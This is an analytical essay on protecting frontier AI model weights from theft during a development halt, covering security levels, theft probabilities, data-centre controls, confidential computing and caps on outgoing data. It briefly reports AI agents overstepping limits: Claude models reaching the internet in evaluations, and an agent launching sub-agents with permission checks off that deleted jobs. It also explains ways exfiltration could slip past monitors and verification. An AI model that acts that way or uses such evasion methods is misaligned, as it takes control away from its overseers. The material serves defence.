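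They also date from 2024, and AI has since made skilled hacking easier. The Hacktron team that took over two OpenAI employee accounts was three researchers from a small Indian firm using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was a test and not a theft. It still suggests that a handful of people can now attempt what once took a larger group. Defenders can use the same tools, but an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

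### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the information (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the rating applies to the companies and not to individual models, so either company may guard some models better than others.

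Anthropic disputes the reviews and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but outside reviewers may overlook weaknesses that an insider would know about, as well as good defences.

Anthropic doesn't rate its own security much higher. Its August report describes protection against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The report excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and says that no frontier developer is secure against either group. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems, so its claim about them is weaker evidence than its admission about its own.

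Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but the two are different. ASL-3 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company could comply with ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which is consistent with what the *Financial Times* reported.

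Anthropic expects protecting models to get harder, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises its reasons. New computing sites keep opening at suppliers whose security varies, and AI improves attackers' skills faster than companies improve their defences. Tighter controls on legitimate use also make theft more attractive, because someone who can no longer get a model's help through an account has more reason to steal the weights. A halt would strengthen this last effect, since it would close the legitimate routes to a dangerous model almost completely.

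The companies already hold things that a foreign state would want. Faisal reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A government that intends to rely on these companies during a halt can probably expect them to keep out most criminals, but should not count on them to keep out a state.

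### The risk of theft over a long halt

RAND's scores concern a single operation, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds rises with the number of attempts, years and organisations holding the model. Suppose that *n* organisations hold a dangerous model, that each has the same chance *p* of having it stolen in a given year, and that outcomes are independent across organisations and years. The chance that nobody steals the model in *t* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ.

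If five holders each have a 5% chance of theft per year, the chance that none of them suffers a theft during a ten-year halt is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰), even though each holder could expect to go about twenty years between thefts. The table shows how this result changes with fewer holders, better security or a different length of halt.

| Holders | Yearly chance of theft at each | No theft in 90 days | No theft in 10 years | No theft in 20 years |
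|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 94% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 99% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99% | 78% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

Security that would probably last through the 90-day waiting period in Amodei's proposal would almost certainly fail during the twenty years proposed in *A Narrow Path*. For five holders to have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a theft, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.2%, or one theft in nearly 500 years. Reducing the number of holders when a halt begins also helps a great deal, and may be quicker than improving security at all five.

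The 5% is an illustration. Nobody has measured the real figure, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the yearly chance were equally likely to be 0.5% or 9.5%, the average would still be 5%, but the chance of no theft in ten years with five holders would be about 39% instead of 8%. Someone unsure how good the security is should therefore not just put a best guess into the formula.

It is also unrealistic to treat thefts as independent. Companies use the same software, cloud suppliers and chips, so one newly discovered flaw could expose several of them at once. For a given yearly risk per holder, thefts that happen together make a long period without any theft more likely. At a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of no theft in ten years would be 8% if thefts from the five holders were independent and 60% if they always happened together. The true figure would lie somewhere between the two.

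Holders also differ in how secure they are, and the least secure one matters most. If four have a yearly theft risk of 0.5% and the fifth has 20%, the chance of no theft in ten years is about 9%, hardly better than with five mediocre holders. The risk will also change from year to year, as defenders learn from attacks and states decide how much effort the model is worth. Even with these corrections, ordinary commercial security is inadequate for a long halt unless its yearly risk is already far below 5%.

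### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

A yearly risk of 0.2% may be unachievable if one of the attackers is a leading state. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

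The main obstacle is that people want to use the model. RAND's design for SL5 keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, but it makes an exception for copies in production. Those copies must receive requests and send answers, and an attacker could try to exploit that connection. RAND says companies need further research before they can serve a model to users at SL5.

Sceptics can also point out that isolation has failed before. RAND counts Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended targets that suffered severe breaches, and the attackers there reached machines with no internet connection. But those attackers had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 has to get more than a terabyte out, which is much easier to notice and block.

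Supporters of stronger security reply that it is useful even if it sometimes fails. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company that reaches SL4 stops most standard operations, so the state has to use one of its few top-priority operations to attack it. The defender also has more opportunities to notice a longer, more complicated operation. In the example above, cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 0.5% raised the chance of ten years without a theft from 8% to 78%, even though no holder was completely safe.

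This reply is convincing for a short pause, which a one-year delay may outlast, but weaker for a long halt. RAND notes that a state that has already built its hacking tools spends far less on one more operation than the full cost of developing them would suggest. If a halt made one withheld model the most valuable target in the world, a state could direct several of its top-priority operations at that model.

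The sceptics are therefore probably right about a dangerous model that stays in use for many years, and nobody should plan a long halt assuming that such a model will never leak. Their argument is much weaker for a model that nobody uses. Once a halt takes a model out of service, its holder can keep the weights on an isolated network and no longer has to serve users securely.

A halt also removes much of the usual objection to stronger security. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. These steps could slow the development of AI models, which is a serious drawback for a company in a race but hardly one for a government that wants development to stop. Rosen also thinks that companies need classified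 threat assessments and specialist help from the US government. RAND generally advises organisations to complete one security level before paying for the next. However, it advises those that must move up several levels within a few years to start immediately on the slowest measures for the higher levels, while they finish the lower ones.

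## Protecting the stored weights

Once a holder knows which of its models are dangerous, it can protect their weights in seven steps. The order matters because the holder can't encrypt or monitor a copy it doesn't know exists. Most of the technology is ordinary, but the steps are hard to carry out because nearly all of them interfere with researchers' daily work on the weights.

### From an inventory to monitoring

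The holder first lists every copy of the weights. It searches its storage, backups, research clusters and cloud accounts, and records which model each copy comes from, where it is and who can read it. Software can find exact duplicates by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different fingerprint, so the holder also has to look for any very large unexplained file.

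The list must include copies of the weights held on other companies' premises. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also supplied separate models to national security users in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. Anthropic's published inventory groups models into categories instead of naming each one. That may be enough for a risk assessment, but an authority that has to account for every copy would need more detail.

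Keeping a list of copies takes researchers little work, since they only have to register the copies they make. The list fails if a copy is missing from it. The holder can estimate how many are missing by having two teams search independently. If one team finds 40 copies, the other finds 30, and 24 appear in both searches, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, although the teams together have found only 46. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard for both teams to find, such as those on a drive in somebody's desk.

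The holder then deletes the copies it doesn't need and moves the rest to as few places as possible. This is one of the cheapest ways to lower the risk of theft. Deleting a file usually leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it, so the holder has to wipe or destroy the drives, including those used for backups. Researchers, however, lose their local copies, have to queue for a central cluster, and can't repeat experiments on deleted checkpoints.

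Centralising the weights makes the remaining site a better target. Frontier data centres already have an "unprecedented concentration of value" that attracts capable states, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). One strong site is still easier to defend than several weak ones, provided the holder puts the savings into defending it. If the number of copies rises between counts, people are making new ones for convenience and centralisation has failed.

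Encrypting the remaining copies makes a stolen drive or leaked backup unreadable without the key, so a thief would need to steal the key as well. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, compared with 1.56 terabytes for the weights of Kimi K3. An employee could write it on a scrap of paper, and no limit on outgoing data would prevent the theft. The holder should therefore keep its master keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request but never reveals it.

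Researchers hardly notice encryption when it works, but a holder that loses the key also loses access to the model. If the log of the device that stores the key contains a request that matches no approved job, that is evidence of misuse. But if someone copied the key before it went into the device, their use of the copy will not appear in the log, and changing the key does not protect files already stolen. A thief can also take the encrypted files now and wait for a way to break the encryption. The National Security Agency's December warning about cryptographic systems makes this a real concern for a halt that is meant to last decades.

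Requiring two people to approve each access to the weights stops a corrupt employee, or someone with a single stolen account, from reaching them alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reaching RAND's highest security level, suggests splitting the key so that neither person's part works alone. At least one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian. The rule makes researchers wait for a colleague and can delay urgent repairs.

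Two-person approval fails when the second person approves everything without looking. The warning signs are approvals within seconds of each request and the same two people handling every request. Rotating the approvers makes collusion harder. Two-person approval is especially important because Anthropic does not claim to stop "sophisticated insiders", a category that requires no special skill and includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

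An authorised user may knowingly or unknowingly run a program that copies the weights. To prevent this, the holder can allow machines near the weights to run only code that reviewers have tested and signed. Only the reviewers' private key can produce a valid signature. The machine checks the signature before it runs the program, and the check fails if the code has changed since it was signed.

This step probably hinders researchers the most. They normally write a few lines of code, try them on the model and adjust them. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit such interactive coding near the weights, so each new experiment there has to go through testing and signing. Researchers may still run unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the secure network. That helps people who only need a model's answers, but not those who study its internal workings.

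A signature proves only that reviewers approved the code, and they may have missed something. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication (SP 800-239) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, which attackers targeted through a malicious add-on component in December 2022. A reviewer who signed a package containing that component would have approved the attack. To check that the rule itself works, the holder can compare the programs that are running with the approved list. If any program is not on the list, the rule has failed to block it.

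Separating the network keeps an intruder who has taken over an office computer from reaching the weights. A company can divide its network into segments and filter the traffic between them, or it can create an air gap, leaving the protected machines with no connection to outside networks. Researchers behind an air gap can't download software or work from home, and must bring in data by an approved route. If some connection has to remain, the company can cap how much data leaves through it.

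People may not notice that a network's separation from the internet has failed until something has crossed the boundary. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. A similar mistake could let weights out. The holder should therefore regularly try to reach the internet from inside the protected network and try to send out dummy files as large as a model.

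Monitoring comes last because the earlier steps define what normal activity looks like. The holder collects records of logins, approvals, key use and data transfers in one place, and software flags anything unusual, such as a researcher who suddenly reads a whole model. Monitoring can interrupt a theft, but it reduces researchers' privacy and produces many false alarms. In February, Anthropic's automated supervisor for its coding agents flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other software removed common false positives and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

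A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use was not being logged when they gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff noticed only because of the deletion, so they might never have known if the agent had copied files instead. The holder can look for such gaps by staging harmless thefts and seeing whether anyone raises the alarm.

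### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic's risk reports show how one leading developer's practice compares with this procedure. In February 2026, Anthropic listed ten "notable" controls on its weights:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Large transfers take longer and are easier to detect |
| Two-party approval | A second employee has to approve access to weights |
| Approved software only | Employees' devices refuse to run any other program |
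| Hardware security keys | Fake login pages can't capture what a thief needs to log in |
| Device authorisation | Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can write weights to storage outside the protected area |
| Short privileged sessions | Powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | An intruder in a less sensitive system can't easily move to others |
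| Central monitoring | Software looks for suspicious patterns across all systems |
| Network source rules | Stolen credentials don't work from unapproved locations |

Half of these controls protect employees' accounts and devices. They are suited to stopping the attackers Anthropic says it can keep out, such as cybercriminals, who often start by stealing a login. Someone who already has authorised access would mainly have to get past two-party approval, the limits on outgoing data and storage, and monitoring.

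Anthropic's list leaves out some of the seven steps, including an inventory, deletion of surplus copies and encryption. Its rule about approved software applies to employees' devices, not to the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic may well do these things without listing them, so an authority that relied on the company during a halt would have to ask whether it does.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls. By then the company had developed stronger models and, as Axios reported, had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Security may still have tightened, because a company can make a data limit or approval rule much stricter without renaming it.

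Outsiders can't tell whether this happened. In August, Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify the six. The only redaction marked in February's list concerned two-party approval. Anthropic may have redacted more in August because it found more weaknesses or because it described them more thoroughly. It has a good reason to keep the caveats from thieves, but a halt authority would need the full text.

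### Gaps in ordinary data centres

All of these steps work only if the machines do what their owner intends, and Guo and Tomlinson describe several reasons why they may not. Servers in a data centre contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It can also change start-up settings and update firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. An attacker who takes over the controller operates below the operating system and can bypass many of its security controls. Malicious firmware may survive even if administrators reinstall the operating system and replace the disks. The best defence is a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that verifies the start-up software before the machine runs it.

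Sharing hardware creates another weakness. Data centres often serve several customers on the same machines and sometimes divide a single chip among them. If the operator does not clear a chip's memory properly after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company can rent a neighbouring server instead of hacking into a Silicon Valley company. A government could remove this risk by requiring holders to keep dangerous weights on machines that nobody else uses. That would be expensive, but it would need no new technology.

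The largest sites are also hard to monitor. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware there fails daily and sometimes hourly, so an unusual event is as likely to be a fault as an attack, and technicians constantly need access for repairs. Some companies train one model across several sites, which lets attackers try to intercept data sent over the long-distance links between them.

Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage companies from buying components from China. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China would delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.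 Such delays could hold up any secure site that a government started building only after an emergency.

Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards. Their draft, which was open for comment until September 2026, covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to a separate project. It also leaves some doubt about who is responsible for security. According to a law firm's analysis, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft treats security as shared among operators, customers and model owners but puts more emphasis on operators. During a halt, holding the model's owner responsible would be clearer, since the owner decides where the weights go and can move them out of an unsafe site.

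### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights only until someone uses them. A chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and whoever controls the machine can then usually read them from its memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using it to protect users' data and using it to protect the model.

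The owner of the weights needs to know what software is running in such an environment before sending them there. The hardware provides evidence of this through attestation. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The owner compares this fingerprint with that of the approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match.

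On current NVIDIA systems, the weights then pass through the main processor. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the processor's trusted environment encrypts them again before they cross to the AI chip, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. This lets a company run a model in someone else's data centre without giving the operator a readable copy. Attestation confirms only which software is running. Irregular, an AI security company, says it lets the parties confirm that the software does not copy or leak the data, but that also requires somebody to examine the software for leaks.

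Current chips are weakest against anyone who can physically open the machine. Red Hat, which sells software for confidential computing, describes weights on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips as "confidential and protected", but Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Someone with access to the hardware could, for example, try to intercept data on the connections between chips. A burglar in a guarded building rarely has enough time to do this, but the building's owner does. Confidential computing therefore offers the least protection against a government that seizes a data centre or breaks a halt agreement on its own territory.

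Software attacks remain possible too. Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's trusted environment, so a flaw in that processor could also expose the weights on the AI chip. An attacker who controls the host computer might also run approved operations in a sequence that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls its own memory and its firmware checks the order of operations. Designers could also merge operations into larger blocks that reviewers have checked for leaks.

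A developer that uses several kinds of chip has to solve these problems for each of them. In October 2025, OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to supplement its NVIDIA chips. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that every chip has a different security design, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

Some developers hope to use the same techniques to tie weights to particular machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so it doesn't show how well the lock would work in practice. Such a lock also protects only encrypted copies, so anyone who extracted the readable weights could run them on other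 suitable hardware. The standard therefore does not provide the hardware-specific models that Barnett and colleagues graded as far from ready.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues combine most of these measures in one design. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

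The draft, published in March 2026 as version 0.1, contains 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Nearly half the controls belong to two families: protecting systems and communications (11) and managing risks from suppliers (9). The draft covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, so a site with all 43 would still need many ordinary controls.

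The design places one protected area inside another. The outer area is a network with no external connections, where staff develop, train and use models. It can link several sites, including offices, by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are within this network and contain every system with direct access to protected weights. Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. If staff need to move more data out than the enclave's capped connection allows, they have to carry it on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance connections could be made safe enough to relax them.

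The buildings follow US rules for facilities that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a chamber with interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them. At least two cleared people must be present at all times. The rules also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

A spy can sometimes reconstruct data from the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Shielding to block these signals surrounds the whole protected area and, within the enclaves, each rack of machines that processes protected weights. The rack shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

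The AI chips inside the racks are the last barrier. A chip has to receive the weights in encrypted form, decrypt them only internally, and encrypt any data again before the host computer can read it. It also has to encrypt everything it sends to other chips, refuse unsigned code and resist tampering. Current chips do not meet all these requirements. Manufacturers have to design these features in before production starts, so AI companies need to request them years in advance.

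The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Some problems may take longer. Outside data can contain hidden attacks on the models that process it, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by sophisticated attackers. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

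Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but their involvement does not commit either company to adopting it. NIST (2026) included the draft in the programme of a workshop on AI data centre security, alongside a talk about a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard is more relevant to what companies can achieve soon, since reviewers reportedly place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

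### Sites that only run or store a model

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a strategy for an SL5 site that, in RAND's view, companies or governments can build now with proven technology. RAND can be more optimistic mainly because this site does much less than the one Thiergart and colleagues have in mind:

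| | RAND's secure inference data centre | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Running trained models | Training, research and internal use |
| Software | Fixed | New code allowed after testing and signing |
| Connections | Limited, with one-way links | No external network, but encrypted links between sites |
| Intended users | National security, emergency response, pilot projects | AI companies close to automating AI research |
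| Timing | Work can start now | 2028 or 2029 |
| Stage | Strategy, with detailed design and prototypes to follow | Preliminary draft |

RAND's design divides the site into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who sends malicious code in through such a link cannot use it to see what the code does. The model's answers must still leave the site, so diodes make theft harder but do not replace a cap on outgoing data. For the most critical components, RAND recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified.

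Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices when they designed a site to withstand state attackers. They set out the steps the site had to perform, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and defined rules for what was left. Their special-purpose site has fixed software, no networking, few people and restricted deliveries, and its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

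Comer, who works at RAND, and Young found that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, a company can't reach SL5 just by adding to a list of controls like Anthropic's, and will eventually have to build a different kind of site. However, their evidence is a design exercise, and nobody has yet shown that such a site can withstand a real attack. RAND says builders can begin now, but the work it recommends starting is detailed design and prototyping, so a site may not be ready soon.

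Training a model requires most of what these designs remove. Developers constantly change their code, bring in large amounts of outside data, save new checkpoints and replace failed chips. At a site that runs a fixed model, reviewers can examine the software once and rely on their conclusions until something changes. Fewer people need to enter, and nobody creates new versions of the weights.

A model that nobody is running needs no AI chips, network connection or decrypted copy, so the holder can keep the weights on encrypted drives in a guarded vault and split the decryption key among people in different places. The drives may be small enough to carry away in a bag, so guards and regular counts of the drives matter more than network security.

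A halt could therefore protect dangerous weights well before 2028. With training stopped, an authority could have most of these weights moved to offline storage almost immediately and later transfer the few models it still needed to sites like RAND's. The public would lose access to those models, because a site with few connections and intermittent service can't serve millions of people.

Safety research is harder to accommodate, although it is one of the main reasons for a halt. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings or retrain it to behave better must run new code close to the weights, which a site with fixed software does not allow. A government could accept weaker security for this work, delay it until weight enclaves exist, or limit it to less dangerous models. Starting with less dangerous models seems safest, but the findings may not apply to the models that caused the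 concern.

Even the task force's planned six-month switch to SL5 would be too slow for a short pause. A company that began the switch on the first day of Amodei's proposed waiting period would not finish before the period ended.

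## Limiting how fast data can leave

Passwords, emails and source code can leave a building in seconds or minutes, but the weights of a large model take up a terabyte or more. So if every connection out of a weight enclave is slow, an intruder who controls all the computers inside needs weeks or months to send out a copy, even if nobody notices the break-in.

### How a cap delays a theft

A simple formula gives the shortest time in which someone could send a model out over a network:

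time = (number of weights × bits per weight) / outgoing rate

A model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A 1 gigabit per second connection could send it in about 2.2 hours, while a 1 megabit per second connection would take about 93 days. These figures are illustrative, since models differ in size and a thief can rarely use a whole connection.

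The draft SL5 Standard includes a cap on how fast data can leave in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which comes from NIST's general catalogue. The catalogue doesn't specify a method, but Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that physically limits the outgoing flow, because an intruder with administrator access could change a limit set in software. They give no figure for the cap, so each organisation has to work one out from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. It must also test regularly whether data can get out.

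Slowing a theft helps most when someone is likely to notice it before it is finished. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 91% of the time. At 5% per day, the same thief would succeed less than 1% of the time, but one who needed only six days would still succeed about three-quarters of the time. A company therefore needs both a tight cap on outgoing data and good monitoring.

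In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data but gave no figure. Security systems can block data flows that look unusually large. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the model weights before anyone noticed, which implies that the limits were not yet that low. It also said that setting them had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems.

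### Why a public service is hard to cap

A model that serves the public has to send out its answers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) allows two bytes per token. At that size, a service producing one million tokens a second sends 1 terabyte in under six days. The cap on its outgoing data has to be higher than that rate to allow for busy periods, so a thief who used the full cap could take 1 terabyte even sooner.

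If a thief replaced users' answers with stolen data, users would complain at once. The thief would have to hide the data inside answers that look normal, a technique known as steganography, and could use only part of the outgoing traffic to carry it.

In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that limiting uploads might be manageable for a company's best model. Companies tend to balance the compute they spend on training a model and on running it, so over its lifetime a model might generate roughly as many tokens as it has weights. That estimate looks optimistic for a popular service, since a model with a trillion weights that generates a million tokens a second reaches that total in about 12 days. It is more plausible for a model that only a company's own staff use. The essay gave about a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break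 into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

How tight the cap can be also depends on the kind of output. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives 240,000 bits of text a day. One image a day raises the total to about 12 million bits, and half an hour of speech raises it to about 243 million. A cap loose enough for speech is therefore about a thousand times looser than one for text. A company can avoid this by keeping the language model behind a cap sized for text and having separate servers outside the cap turn its answers into speech or pictures.

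### Sending less and counting it

The holder can lower the cap if it processes answers before they leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results, or sending out only an experiment plan for weaker models to carry out. Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can run inside the enclave, where their traffic does not count towards the cap.

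The holder can also compress answers by running the same weak model on both sides of the boundary and sending only the information needed to correct its predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced answers to about 10% of their original size without losing any information, and to about 3% by first having the model rewrite them more briefly. If the million-token service could lower its cap in proportion, the six-day theft would take about two months with the first method and six months with the second. But lossless compression requires both sides to calculate exactly the same predictions, and a small rounding difference can garble the rest of an answer.

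The same researchers also tried a more extreme method, in which a weak model drafts an answer and improves it with ten yes-or-no replies from a strong one, so only ten bits have to leave the enclave. On easier tests, this recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models, but much of that gain came from the weak model checking its own work. On harder tests it recovered only 7% to 38%, so it is a poor substitute for using the strong model directly.

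The holder also needs to measure how much data leaves. Redwood Research suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre so that several independent devices, ideally from different manufacturers, measure the same traffic. An intruder would then have to compromise all of them to hide a leak. Comparing the measured traffic with the number of requests can show whether a server is sending more than its users asked for.

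### Checking that answers are genuine

Running the model again can reveal data hidden in answers of normal length, which measuring the amount of output would miss. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A trusted second server that knows the request and the seed can work out which tokens the model should have chosen. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a random sample of answers this way. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the second server can process the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

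The two servers will sometimes produce different tokens even when neither has been tampered with. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The checker has to tolerate such differences, and a thief can hide data in them. In the tests, only about 2% of tokens could be used this way. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the amount of data a thief could hide in the answers to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, slowing theft more than 200-fold. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

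That estimate depends heavily on the amount of traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could still leak about 40 megabits per second past such a check, enough to send out 1 terabyte in under three days. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that the slowdown falls to between 60-fold and 118-fold if the attacker also chooses the requests. Checking answers can therefore supplement a cap on how fast data leaves, but cannot replace it.

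The method also assumes that the second server and the logs can be trusted, that a thief cannot predict which answers will be checked, and that data has no other way out, such as through the timing of messages. It detects a leak only after the answer has been sent, unless the company holds each answer until it passes the check.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how much suspicious evidence should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the original method classes as dangerous. This rule gave false alarms on nearly all honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of two kinds of leak. The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below 1%, provided the requests, model and equipment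 stay as they were during calibration. It typically caught the simpler leaks within 6 to 14 answers.

Leaks by an attacker who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one model, the method caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token, but on another it missed leaks of 0.030 bits per token over 250 answers. At that rate, a service generating a million tokens per second would need more than eight years to leak 1 terabyte. A 256-bit encryption key, however, could leak in about 8,400 tokens, which is another reason to keep keys in a separate device.

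Removing the rounding differences would remove most of the room for hiding data in answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the same computation can give identical results every time if the operator fixes and records the right conditions, so any mismatch counts as a failure. Cankaya and colleagues see this as one of the main remedies, because hidden data in answers is by far the largest remaining leak in their design.

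### How a halt allows tighter caps

A model withdrawn from public use under a halt needs almost no outgoing traffic. If it is in offline storage, it has no connection to cap. If a small group still uses it for safety research, a cap of 1 kilobit per second would let out about five million tokens a day, too much for thirty people to read in full. At that rate, the 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave. Researchers who study the model's internal workings produce far more data than the cap allows, so they would have to work inside the enclave.

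Because there would be so few answers, the holder could also check each one before releasing it. Customers of a public service would object to the delay and the cost, but a small research group could probably accept both.

A halt also makes slow theft more worthwhile. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak lasting months or years may be harmless because the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. But during a halt, a stolen model keeps its value, so the cap has to hold for as long as the halt lasts.

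### Ways round a cap

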